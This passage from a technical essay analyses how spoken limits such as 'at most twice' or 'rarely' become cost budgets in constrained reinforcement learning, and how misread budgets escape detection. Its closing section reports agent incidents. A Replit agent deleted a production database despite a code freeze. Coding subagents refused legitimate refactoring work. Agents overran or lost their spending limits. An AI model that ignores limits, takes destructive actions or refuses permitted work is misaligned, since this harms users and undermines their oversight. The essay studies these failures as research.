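An engineer can add the lower bound as a second constraint, in which each event costs −1 and the budget is $-L$.

The median respondent would accept up to 339 for "around 300", so if the phrase is a cap, setting it at 339 would be too high for many speakers. A cap of 300 should be acceptable to nearly all of them and would reduce the agent's budget only slightly.

### Testing "rarely" directly

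None of these experiments told an agent to do something "only rarely" and then counted how often the agent did it. Tabach's experiment comes closest, but it used words for the size of a change. The surveys asked people for numbers without giving them an agent to limit.

A researcher could fairly easily test whether an agent treats "rarely" as a share of its steps or as a fixed number. They could give the agent tasks of 100 and 1,000 steps in which contacting an expert is often useful, and limit the contacts with "rarely", "sometimes", "at most five" or nothing at all. If the agent treats "rarely" as a share, it should make about ten times as many contacts in the longer tasks, but if it treats it as a fixed number, the count should stay about the same. The runs without a limit would show whether the agent seldom contacts experts even when nothing restricts it.

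The test would also need people to judge the results. Before seeing any runs, the person who sets the limit could write down how many contacts they would accept, then judge several runs with different numbers of contacts. If someone writes "three" but is content with a run that has eight, their stated number is a poor budget, and a system trained to predict it would learn the wrong target.

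## Whether a budget on average cost says what "at most twice" says

The standard constraint, under which Yang and colleagues trained POLCO, limits only the average over many episodes. A system can therefore read "at most twice" correctly, set the budget to 2, count every step on lava, and still enforce a different limit. Suppose an agent stays off lava in 80% of its episodes and takes ten steps on it in each of the rest. Its average is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which meets the budget exactly, but it exceeds "at most twice" by eight steps in one episode out of five.

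### Why training can produce such an agent

An algorithm that maximises reward under an average budget can earn more by using the budget unevenly across episodes. Suppose a key lies behind a strip of lava four squares wide, and nothing else on the board is worth crossing lava for. An agent that may never take more than two steps on lava has to give up the key. Under an average budget of 2, the best policy is to cross and collect the key in half of the episodes. Each crossing breaks the speaker's limit of "at most twice".

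An agent can also save its budget in some situations and spend it in others. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports this in a simulated double pendulum, where two standard algorithms learned to put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others. They met the limit on average, but the cost of individual runs varied widely.

The Lagrange multiplier cannot correct this, because its update uses only the average cost. With a budget of two, the multiplier stays the same whether an agent takes two steps on lava in every episode or ten steps in a fifth of episodes and none in the rest.

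Tetteh and Fleming measured how unevenly cost was spread across episodes. They ran each trained agent for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Only one of their five algorithms had met the budget of 25, with an average cost of 19. Its worst ten episodes averaged 139, so the other ninety averaged less than 6. On two harder tasks, the worst ten averaged between 246 and 455, though those agents were also over budget on average.

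### How little an average guarantees

Markov's inequality gives the most that anyone can conclude from the average alone. Let $N$ be the number of steps on lava in an episode. Episodes with three or more steps contribute at least 3 each to the average, and the others contribute at least 0, so

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \ge 3\,P(N \ge 3), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad P(N \ge 3) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{3}.$$

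With an average of 2, the agent can break the limit in up to two thirds of its episodes. For example, an agent that takes three steps in two thirds of its episodes and none in the rest averages exactly 2.

An engineer could try to fix this by lowering the average budget. To guarantee that at most 1% of episodes break the limit, the budget would have to be 0.03 or less. But an agent that takes exactly two steps in every episode never breaks the limit, and its average is about 67 times that budget. Under a budget of 0.03, it could take its two steps in only three out of 200 episodes. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that lowering an average budget until the agent respects a strict limit can sacrifice an arbitrarily large part of the reward it could have earned.

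The engineer can do better by assuming a distribution for the counts. If they follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 2, they exceed the limit in 32% of episodes, and lowering the average to 0.44 reduces this to 1%. But the counts may not follow that distribution, and an algorithm that benefits from using its budget unevenly across episodes will tend to move away from it.

Markov's inequality is less wasteful for a flat ban. If an agent averages 0.01 forbidden steps per episode, at most 1% of its episodes contain any. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training cost on this principle. For an episode of $T+1$ steps and an acceptable risk $\delta$, each unsafe step costs $1 - \delta/(T+1)$, each safe step costs $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the budget is zero. Without discounting, this keeps the average number of unsafe steps, and therefore the chance of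 taking any, at or below $\delta$. The constraint on the average is stricter than a limit on that chance. An agent that enters an unsafe area in 1% of its episodes and stays there for ten steps meets a 1% risk limit but fails the constraint, because it averages 0.1 unsafe steps per episode.

### What discounting does to a count

Discounting, which makes later steps count for less, loosens the limit further. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the agent can take more steps on lava the longer it waits:

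| When the agent first steps on lava | Consecutive steps on lava that fit into a budget of 2 |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | 2 |
| Step 100 | 5 |
| Step 200 | 16 |
| Step 300 | 52 |
| Step 390 or later | no limit |

From step 390 onwards, all the steps that remain add up to less than 2, even in an episode that never ends.

The rule that Sootla and colleagues use to update the remaining budget $z$ makes the effect easy to see:

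$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = h .$$

Dividing by a discount of 0.99 at every step makes an unspent budget grow by about 1% per step, so a budget of 2 becomes about 5.5 after 100 steps. The paper's own experiments use a discount of 1.

The discount does no harm to the average only if every step has a 1% chance of being the last, because the discounted sum is then the number of steps on lava that the agent can expect to take before the episode ends. Otherwise the agent may train on one limit and face another in use. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the algorithms they tested learn their estimates from discounted costs, although the evaluation counts every step in full.

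### Limiting the chance of going over

A limit on probability is closer to what the speaker said. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study limits of this form, which without discounting is

$$P_\pi\Big(\sum_t c_t \le h\Big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

With $h = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the agent must take no more than two steps on lava in at least 99% of its episodes. The agent that takes ten steps in a fifth of its episodes fails. Somebody still has to choose $\delta$, because "at most twice" does not specify a value for it.

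Probability limits are harder to train for than average budgets. If the rules of the environment are known, an average budget leads to a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently, but a probability limit does not, because it depends on the total cost of the whole episode. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) notes that the two kinds of limit would still disagree even with unlimited data, and that calculating the risk step by step requires knowing the cost so far.

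Suppose an agent has three moves left on a path beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping onto the lava on each move.

| Steps on lava still allowed | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 0 | 27.1% |

The agent's position and its possible moves are the same in all three rows. An algorithm that knows only the position cannot distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. Lu and Yi therefore add the remaining budget $b$ to the state. If the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, the probability $q$ of exceeding the limit is

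$$q(s, b, t) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; q\big(s',\, b - c(s,a),\, t+1\big),$$

with $q = 1$ once $b$ is negative. The calculation starts at the end of the episode, where $q$ is 0 if the agent is still within its budget, and works backwards.

A probability limit, however, doesn't account for how far the agent goes over. A third step on lava already makes the episode a violation, so a fourth or a fortieth makes no difference. In the 1% of episodes that are allowed to be violations, the agent may stay on lava until the end. A budget on the average of the worst 10% of episodes penalises larger overruns more, but it still lets some episodes exceed two steps.

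### A hard cap

"At most twice" in its ordinary sense allows no exceptions. McMahan and Zhu write this as

$$P_\pi\Big(\text{for every } k:\; \sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le h\Big) = 1 .$$

For steps on lava, checking the count at every moment gives the same result as checking it at the end, because the count never falls. The results can differ only when some costs are negative, as in a limit on the ratio of searches to expert contacts, because the total can then rise above the budget and fall back below it.

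Their solution adds the running total to the state and removes every action that could push it over the limit. This leaves no constraint, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the policy with the most reward. For "at most twice", each state gets three copies, one for each count from 0 to 2. These counts match the states of the automaton for "at most twice", except for the state that marks a broken limit, which is no longer needed.

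The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The difficulty comes from costs of arbitrary size, which make choosing what fits in the budget like packing a knapsack with items of different weights. A single small count, such as "at most twice", avoids this because the total can only be zero, one or two.

Sootla and colleagues had already included the remaining budget in the state in 2022, drawing on older work in control theory. Their agent can still take any action, but it is penalized on every step after it exceeds the budget. The penalty is infinite in theory but a fixed number in practice. On a simple pendulum task, every test run stayed within the budget, while agents trained on average cost exceeded it in some runs. On a harder navigation task, a few runs still went over. Raising the penalty to 10,000 or more did not help and produced additional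 extreme runs, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems. When they left the remaining budget out of the state, the agent in the double pendulum task became too cautious and did not use all of its budget.

Tetteh and Fleming tried a similar penalty and three other approaches on a task that involved navigating among many hazards. As they strengthened the penalties, the agents almost stopped doing the task, yet their worst ten episodes still had an average cost of about 130 or more, against a budget of 25. But on two simulated running tasks, several methods, even a standard Lagrangian method with a lower budget, brought the worst episodes within budget and kept the reward high. They suggest the difference depends on whether the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

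So a training penalty does not dependably enforce a hard cap. Blocking the action does, but only if software can block it. A program can refuse to send a third email, but once a robot is sliding towards a hazard, there is no action left to block. If any move near lava can end in a slip, a hard cap may force the agent to stay well away from lava or may be impossible to meet. A probability limit is then the strictest limit that makes sense.

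Removing actions can also leave the agent with no allowed action. McMahan and Zhu note that an agent can make a series of moves that each stay within budget and still reach a place where every further move would exceed it. The agent can foresee this and take another route if it plans with the count in its state, but not if it relies on a counter that only checks the next action.

### Agents that accept any budget

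Most of the methods from 2025 and 2026 that train one agent for many budgets still aim at an average cost, or report only an average. They may therefore be less suited to "at most twice" than they seem, even though some of the agents trained this way see how much of the budget is left.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* removes actions whose lowest achievable future cost is above the remaining budget. Subtracting each cost as it occurs keeps the agent within its limit if chance plays no part. Otherwise, the method also raises the budget after bad luck and lowers it after good luck. Suppose an agent has a budget of 2 and can take a path that is equally likely to require four steps on lava or none. The expected cost is 2, so the method allows the path. Ignoring discounting, the budget then becomes 4 after bad luck and 0 after good luck. The average cost stays at 2, as the method guarantees, but half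 of the episodes contain four steps on lava.

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reward is a flexible target while a cost budget is a rigid boundary. They train on recorded behaviour, discard every recording that went over the budget, and relabel the rest so that each starts with the full budget. The agent's average cost stayed within the budget on 35 of 38 tasks.

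They also prove a lower bound on the probability of staying within the budget. If each step costs at most 1, an episode has $H$ steps and the agent aims to stay $m$ below its budget after allowing for prediction errors, the probability is at least

$$1 - e^{-m^2/(2H)} .$$

This works for large budgets but not for small ones. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a 99% guarantee needs a margin of 96, which fits within a limit of 300. With a limit of 2, even a margin equal to the whole budget gives only a 0.2% guarantee.

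*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* is more informative because it reports how often the agents went over. It compares two agents that receive their remaining budget at every step. One of them, A-Lag, also adjusts a Lagrange multiplier after each episode. Each test used a budget drawn at random from a range. In the last three columns, the figure for the agent without the multiplier comes first and the one for A-Lag second:

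| Task | Range of budgets | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with hidden obstacles | 1 to 15 | 3.9 / 3.5 | 23% / 18% | 2.6 / 2.2 |
| Navigation, simple robot | 10 to 50 | 10.0 / 9.7 | 14% / 14% | 30 / 28 |
| Navigation, car | 10 to 50 | 14.8 / 11.8 | 21% / 16% | 28 / 24 |
| Running, two-legged | 0 to 15 | 3.7 / 3.6 | 12% / 16% | 20 / 13 |
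| Running, four-legged | 0 to 15 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 36% / 18% | 6 / 12 |

On every task the average cost was well below the middle of the budget range, yet the agents exceeded their budgets in 12% to 36% of episodes. Some of these overruns are less surprising because a budget near zero leaves hardly any room, but the average alone would not have shown any of them. Ranking the agents by average cost would also have been wrong on the two-legged task, where A-Lag had the lower average but exceeded the budget more often. On the four-legged task, A-Lag exceeded the budget half as often, but by twice as much.

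*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks each action before the agent takes it, using the remaining budget and time to set the highest cost allowed for the next step. This suits fuel or money, which an agent can spend in small amounts, but it could go wrong for counts. If the threshold were the budget left divided by the steps left, an agent with two lava steps left in its budget and 100 moves to go would have a threshold of 0.02. A step on lava costs 1, so the check would block it even though the speaker allowed two.

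### When an average is the better reading

None of this makes average budgets a mistake in general. Some words describe a rate, and "rarely" is one of them. The video game company Ubisoft used rates in 2022 in a method called direct behaviour specification, which trains game characters that players would find natural. One character had learned to cross a map well but kept jumping for no reason. A designer who wants less jumping does not know how many points to deduct for each jump, but can easily say that the character should jump at most 10% of the time. The cost is 1 on each step with a jump and 0 otherwise. For a long episode the limit is then

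$$(1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le 0.1 .$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the discounted sum into a share of time between 0 and 1, weighted toward early steps. With a discount of 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight, so a character that jumps mostly in later steps would seem to jump less than it does.

A hard cap would suit this designer badly. Suppose the character jumps on a random 10% of its steps and an episode lasts 20 steps. It will jump more than twice in 32% of episodes, and a cap of two would treat these as violations, although the character jumps at exactly the rate the designer asked for. In an episode of five steps, 10% is half a jump, so a cap rounded down to a whole number would forbid jumping. An average lets the character jump when it has to and compensate by jumping less at other times.

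But even "rarely" does not fit an average over all episodes perfectly. A character that never jumps on nine maps and jumps constantly on the tenth meets the 10% limit, but a player on the tenth map would not say that it rarely jumps. The same problem arises with an assistant that serves ten managers and sends all its emails for one of them. Each manager who said "rarely" was presumably thinking of their own experts. The average should therefore cover a period and a set of events that the speaker would see as a single whole.

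Someone who says "at most twice" may want a limit on the average. If every step on lava wears down the robot's wheels by the same amount, an owner who runs thousands of episodes cares about the total wear, which depends only on the average. A limit on the average is not enough when the harm jumps at a particular count. A person who tells an agent to try a PIN "at most twice" may know that the third wrong attempt locks the card, and making fewer attempts on other days does not prevent that. Software usually cannot tell which kind of limit the speaker has in mind, so a hard cap, which also matches the literal meaning of the phrase, is the safer default for a stated count.

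### Which form suits which phrase

| Phrase | Form of limit | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| "at most twice", "up to five times" | hard cap on the count | the counting window |
| "never", where software can block the action | hard cap of zero | what counts as the event |
| "never", where accidents can happen | limit on the probability of any event | the acceptable probability |
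| "twice a day on average" | average budget | how many days to average over |
| "about 10% of the time" | rate | what the 10% is a share of |
| "rarely", "sometimes" | rate, with a hard cap if a burst would do harm | the rate, the window and the cap |

The last row needs two limits because a rate alone permits bursts. A manager who wants an assistant to contact outside experts "only rarely" may be content with one contact a week on average, but not with twenty in one week after nineteen quiet ones. A cap of three in any week prevents this, while still allowing contacts unused in quiet weeks to be made in busier ones. The system can read both limits back to the manager as "about one a week, and never more than three".

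## What follows when the budget is misread

A limit can take the right form and still contain the wrong number. Suppose a robot's owner says "cross the lava at most twice", and each crossing lets the robot fetch one object. The objects are worth 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0.5 points, and the robot fetches the most valuable ones first. If it uses its whole budget, the results are:

| Budget the system extracts | Reward | Forbidden crossings |
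|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 (what the owner meant) | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 3 |

With a budget of one, the robot breaks no rule but looks unhelpful, and the owner may blame the missing object on poor planning. With a budget of five, it makes three forbidden crossings in every episode but earns 28% more reward than a robot with the correct budget, so someone comparing the two by reward alone would choose the one that breaks the limit.

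### What one crossing is worth

The Lagrange multiplier, the penalty that training puts on each crossing, shows how much a misreading changes the reward. At the true limit of two crossings, the multiplier lies between 3 and 6, because any penalty in that range leads the robot to make the crossings that earn 10 and 6 and skip the one that earns 3. The robot loses 6 points if the system reads the limit as one and gains 3 if the system reads it as three.

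Misreading a limit by one matters more when the limit is tighter. If the owner allows a single crossing, the multiplier is between 6 and 10, and reading the limit as zero loses 10 points. If the owner allows five, reading the limit as four loses half a point. On a board with only two objects, a limit of five does not restrict the robot. The multiplier is zero, and the robot behaves the same whether the system reads the limit as five or fifty.

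The multiplier measures only reward, but the owner's choice of two suggests how much damage a crossing does. Suppose every crossing does the same damage and the owner knew what the objects were worth. Then they would have chosen two only if each crossing did between 3 and 6 points of damage. Reading the limit as one gives up 6 points of reward but avoids at least 3 points of damage, so the owner is at most 3 points worse off. Reading it as five earns the most reward but leaves the owner worst off. It adds 4.5 points of reward and 9 to 18 points of damage, a net loss of 4.5 to 13.5 points.

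### Limits that are too tight

Several experiments show how serious the effects of a wrong budget can be. The researchers changed the budget deliberately, so the results do not show how often systems misread it.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trained simulated robots on six tasks, each with a cost threshold suited to its difficulty. They then repeated the training with a threshold of 20 for every task. The cost counts collisions in the first three tasks and steps above a speed limit in the others. For an agent that received the true costs, the returns were:

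| Task | Usual threshold | Return | Return with a threshold of 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 23.5 | 23.5 | none |
| Push a box | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | −62% |
| Press buttons | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | −71% |
| Run (half-cheetah) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | +7% |
| Run (two-legged walker) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | +1% |
| Run (humanoid) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | +6% |

Halving the threshold for the button task removed most of the return. Quadrupling the threshold for the running tasks raised the return by at most 7%, but the robots spent about four times as many steps over the speed limit. An owner who saw only the returns would notice the first error but might mistake the second for an improvement.

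A multiplier can also rise very steeply as a limit tightens. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, had a small language model write 20 answers to each prompt. Their software picked the answer with the highest value of helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harmfulness, using scores from two other models. Lower harm scores are safer and can be negative. The researchers set different limits on the average harm score and calculated the multiplier for each:

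| Limit on the average harm score | Multiplier | Average harm score of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5 | none | impossible to meet |

Misreading −3 as −2 would change nothing, because the most helpful answers already average −3.5. Multiplying the multipliers by the step size gives a rough estimate that tightening the limit from −4 to −4.25 loses between 0.15 and 0.42 points, and tightening it from −4.25 to −4.5 loses between 0.42 and 4.3. One more misreading in the same direction would set a limit the software cannot meet.

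Long tasks follow a different pattern, because they may earn nothing until they are finished. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, tested agents on 50 tasks based on work at a payments company. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted each task three times with no limit on tool calls, and succeeded in 65 of 150 runs. The researchers then calculated how many successes would have remained under a cap, which they set as a multiple of the number of calls in a reference solution:

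| Cap on tool calls | Successful runs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times the reference | 1 |
| 1.5 times the reference | 10 |
| 2 times the reference | 40 |
| none | 65 |

Raising the cap from 1.2 to 1.5 times the reference saves nine runs, and raising it from 1.5 to 2 saves thirty. An extra call therefore helps more in the higher range, whereas each extra lava crossing helps less than the one before. In tasks like these, a misreading does the most damage when it lowers the cap from just above what the agent needs to just below it.

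These figures probably overstate what a tight cap would do to an agent that was told about it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was given no reason to save calls, and most of its extra calls were database queries. It made 111 queries per run, compared with 59 in the reference solutions, but about the same number of calls to carry out business operations. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded equally often with 118 calls per run, only 6% more than the reference average.

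A limit that is far too tight can produce a warning. If the multiplier keeps climbing, an engineer has a reason to check the number against the original sentence. The agent could also warn the speaker directly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that at every step an agent should estimate the least and the most it still has to spend, and raise an alert when it will probably not finish within its budget. A speaker who gets this alert can reply, "I said two, not one." In tests of five leading agents, the more capable ones were not reliably better at estimating, although training improved the estimates. A limit that is too loose triggers no alert, because the agent finishes within it.

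### Limits that are too loose

The harm from a loose limit depends on whether the agent uses the extra allowance, and there are signs that agents do. On the 72 EcoAgent-Bench tasks that a cheap search could solve, Wu and colleagues found that all three models spent more when they had a larger budget. Gemini used the expensive deep-research tool on 19% of these tasks when it had the loosest budget. A ceiling can even work as a target. In *Subagents don't maximize parallel dispatch*, a support thread for the code editor Cursor, a user wanted the agent to launch more helpers at once. The person who replied recommended writing "up to 4 in parallel" in the instructions.

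Reversible and irreversible overruns need different safeguards. If an agent makes five web searches instead of two, its owner can read the log afterward, correct the limit and perhaps get the money back. If it emails five clients instead of two, the owner can still correct the limit, but three clients have already received emails they shouldn't have. A check before the third email would prevent this only if it used the correct limit.

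Sometimes an agent can reverse the effect of breaking a limit, but it has still broken the limit. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent pays out all $60, and a later refund restores the balance. In four of its runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached its goal after breaking a rule of this kind and ended with enough money in the account. A check of the final balance would have passed all four runs.

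A misreading also repeats in every episode. Over 1,000 episodes, a robot that reads two as five makes 3,000 forbidden crossings, while one that has the correct budget but slips once in every hundred episodes makes ten. The repeated error is easy to find if somebody checks for it. An owner who compares a random one in twenty episodes with the original limit will find it after 20 episodes on average, when the robot has made 60 forbidden crossings. That delay may be acceptable for web searches but not for emails to clients. For irreversible actions, it is safer to start with a strict budget, such as the one given by the quantile rule, and raise it once the speaker has seen a few runs.

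With many agents, it matters whether they share one reading of the limit. Suppose the chance of a misreading is 5%. If 100 agents read the limit independently, about five will get it wrong, and the disagreement between their budgets will reveal the problem. If one interpreter reads it and passes the number to all of them, there is a 95% chance that every agent has the right budget and a 5% chance that none does. The expected number of agents with the wrong budget is five in both cases, but the shared error is worse if the harm comes from all of them exceeding the limit at once, for example by overloading a server. It also can't be found by comparing the agents' budgets, because they all match. Separate readings by copies of one model may offer little protection, since the copies will tend to make the same mistake.

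### Why the error hides

A system that checks its behavior against its own reading of a limit will not detect a misreading. Let $h$ be the limit the owner meant, $\hat{h}$ the budget the system extracted and $C$ the number of crossings. The system reports an excess of $\max(0, C - \hat{h})$, while the true excess is $\max(0, C - h)$. If the robot uses exactly its budget, $C = \hat{h}$ and the reported excess is zero, however wrong $\hat{h}$ is. With $\hat{h} = 5$ and $h = 2$, the true excess is three, but the training algorithm and the external counter both report zero because both use $\hat{h}$.

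Li, Ruan and Geng's main experiments contain a close parallel. Their agents received neither the cost nor the threshold and had to learn both from feedback, which compared pairs of runs and marked each run as safe or unsafe. (A program that knew the true costs supplied this feedback in place of people.) One system, PPO-BT, learned from the comparisons with a standard statistical method and treated a learned cost of zero as its limit:

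| Task | PPO-BT's own measure of cost (limit 0) | True cost | True limit | Return | Return of an agent given the true limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0.1 | 27.0 | 20 | 24.3 | 23.5 |
| Push a box | 1.6 | 41.9 | 35 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Press buttons | −0.5 | 50.8 | 40 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

PPO-BT was close to its limit on every task by its own measure, but its true costs were 20% to 35% too high. On the first task it also earned slightly more reward than the agent with the true limit, although the difference is within the variation between training runs. Li and colleagues trace the error to a few runs with very high costs, in which one collision led to many more. PPO-BT underestimated how much these runs raised the average. Its self-assessment failed in the same way as that of an agent that misreads a number in a sentence, although PPO-BT had not misread one.

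Classification accuracy did not reveal the problem. On the button task, PPO-BT correctly labelled 82% of runs as safe or unsafe. The researchers' own system, PbCRL, correctly labelled only 80%, yet its true cost was 37.5, within the limit of 40. New labels during training helped more, reducing PbCRL's true cost on the first task from 22.7, above the limit of 20, to 18.5.

Labels reveal a wrong budget only if they cover runs on both sides of the limit. *TraCeS* (2025) notes that many combinations of cost and threshold can fit such labels equally well when a model learns both from them. If the owner accepts a run with one crossing and rejects a run with five, any budget from one to four fits. If the owner also accepts a run with two crossings and rejects one with three, only a budget of two fits, as with the short runs in a read-back test.

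Mathematical guarantees do not correct a misread budget, because they take the budget as given. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies a cleaning agent whose score deliberately differs from what its designer wants. It shows how a hard cap on cost would guarantee a bound on the agent's true performance. If someone enters the wrong cap, the guarantee still holds, but for a different bound.

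An evaluator therefore needs the speaker's limit from a separate source, such as the original sentence or the speaker's verdict on a few runs. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates records that could serve a similar purpose. They show what each participant in a purchase saw, which can help when someone disputes the purchase, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A record for a limit would need to include the original sentence, the extracted budget and the count.

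A separate judge may still miss the error if it works from a general impression of quality. Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate answers chosen with no penalty for harm, with the correct multiplier, and with a multiplier more than three times too high. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness hardly differed among the three. The two ratings also tended to rise and fall together, which suggests the judge was mostly rating overall quality.

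To catch a budget that is too low, the evaluator has to look for unused budget when there was still something worth using it on, such as the 6-point object left on the far side of the lava. Counting violations cannot reveal that a budget is too low.

### Documented cases

There seems to be no public record of an agent in everyday use that misread a stated number and acted on it.

The closest documented case involves the scope of a limit. Pico (2026) describes a fault report about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A user had asked five subagents to restructure parts of a legitimate open-source project, and three refused to write any code. Whenever an agent read a file, the software added a reminder that it must refuse to improve the code. The reminder was meant to stop Claude from helping with malware, but the sentence containing the ban did not mention malware. The main agent understood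 the purpose, while the three subagents took the sentence literally and applied the ban to all code. The wording was arguably as much to blame as the reading. The user noticed the problem only because the subagents openly refused.

Better-known incidents seem to have other causes. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, quote its statement that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The agent stated the limit correctly afterwards, which suggests that it had ignored the freeze rather than misread it. But this is weak evidence, because a model's later explanation may not match what led to the action.

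An agent can also lose a limit it was given. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly real world cautionary tales* describes a user named Yue, who tested an agent on a dummy inbox and then gave it a real one. The real inbox was so large that the agent lost its original instruction, and Yue had to switch off the computer to stop it.

In other cases nobody had set a limit, so better interpretation of language would not have helped. In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) describes an accounting agent at a financial company that kept trying to repair one corrupted record. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up a bill of about $50,000.

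Sometimes the number is right but the software fails to enforce it, as in many of the reports in Khan's overrun catalogue. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) reports a company test in which a one-cent ceiling stopped two runs only after their estimated costs reached 48 and 40 cents. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who had set a monthly spending limit of $600 ended July with a total of $812.47. An early version of Sikaroudi's agent library let runs continue after they used up their dollar budget.

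Even if an agent had misread a budget, existing records would make that hard to recognise. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. One of these, boundary violation, covers agents that went beyond what their users understood they had delegated, but it doesn't separate limits the agent misread from limits it ignored. Benchmarks have similar categories. *HINTBench* (2026) gives the example of a user who sets a hotel budget below 800 yuan and an agent that books a room for 1,200. The agent may have misread the budget, forgotten it or decided to exceed it, and all three would count as the same error. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) uses a single category for ignoring an implicit instruction and misinterpreting it.

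Training records can also leave it unclear whether the budget was misread. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) finds that agents often exceed even a correct budget during training because they underestimate future costs.

The public databases are also more likely to include cases where an agent read a limit too loosely than cases where it read one too strictly. Both databases collect cases that caused harm or public controversy, and an agent that emails one expert when its user allowed two will rarely cause either.
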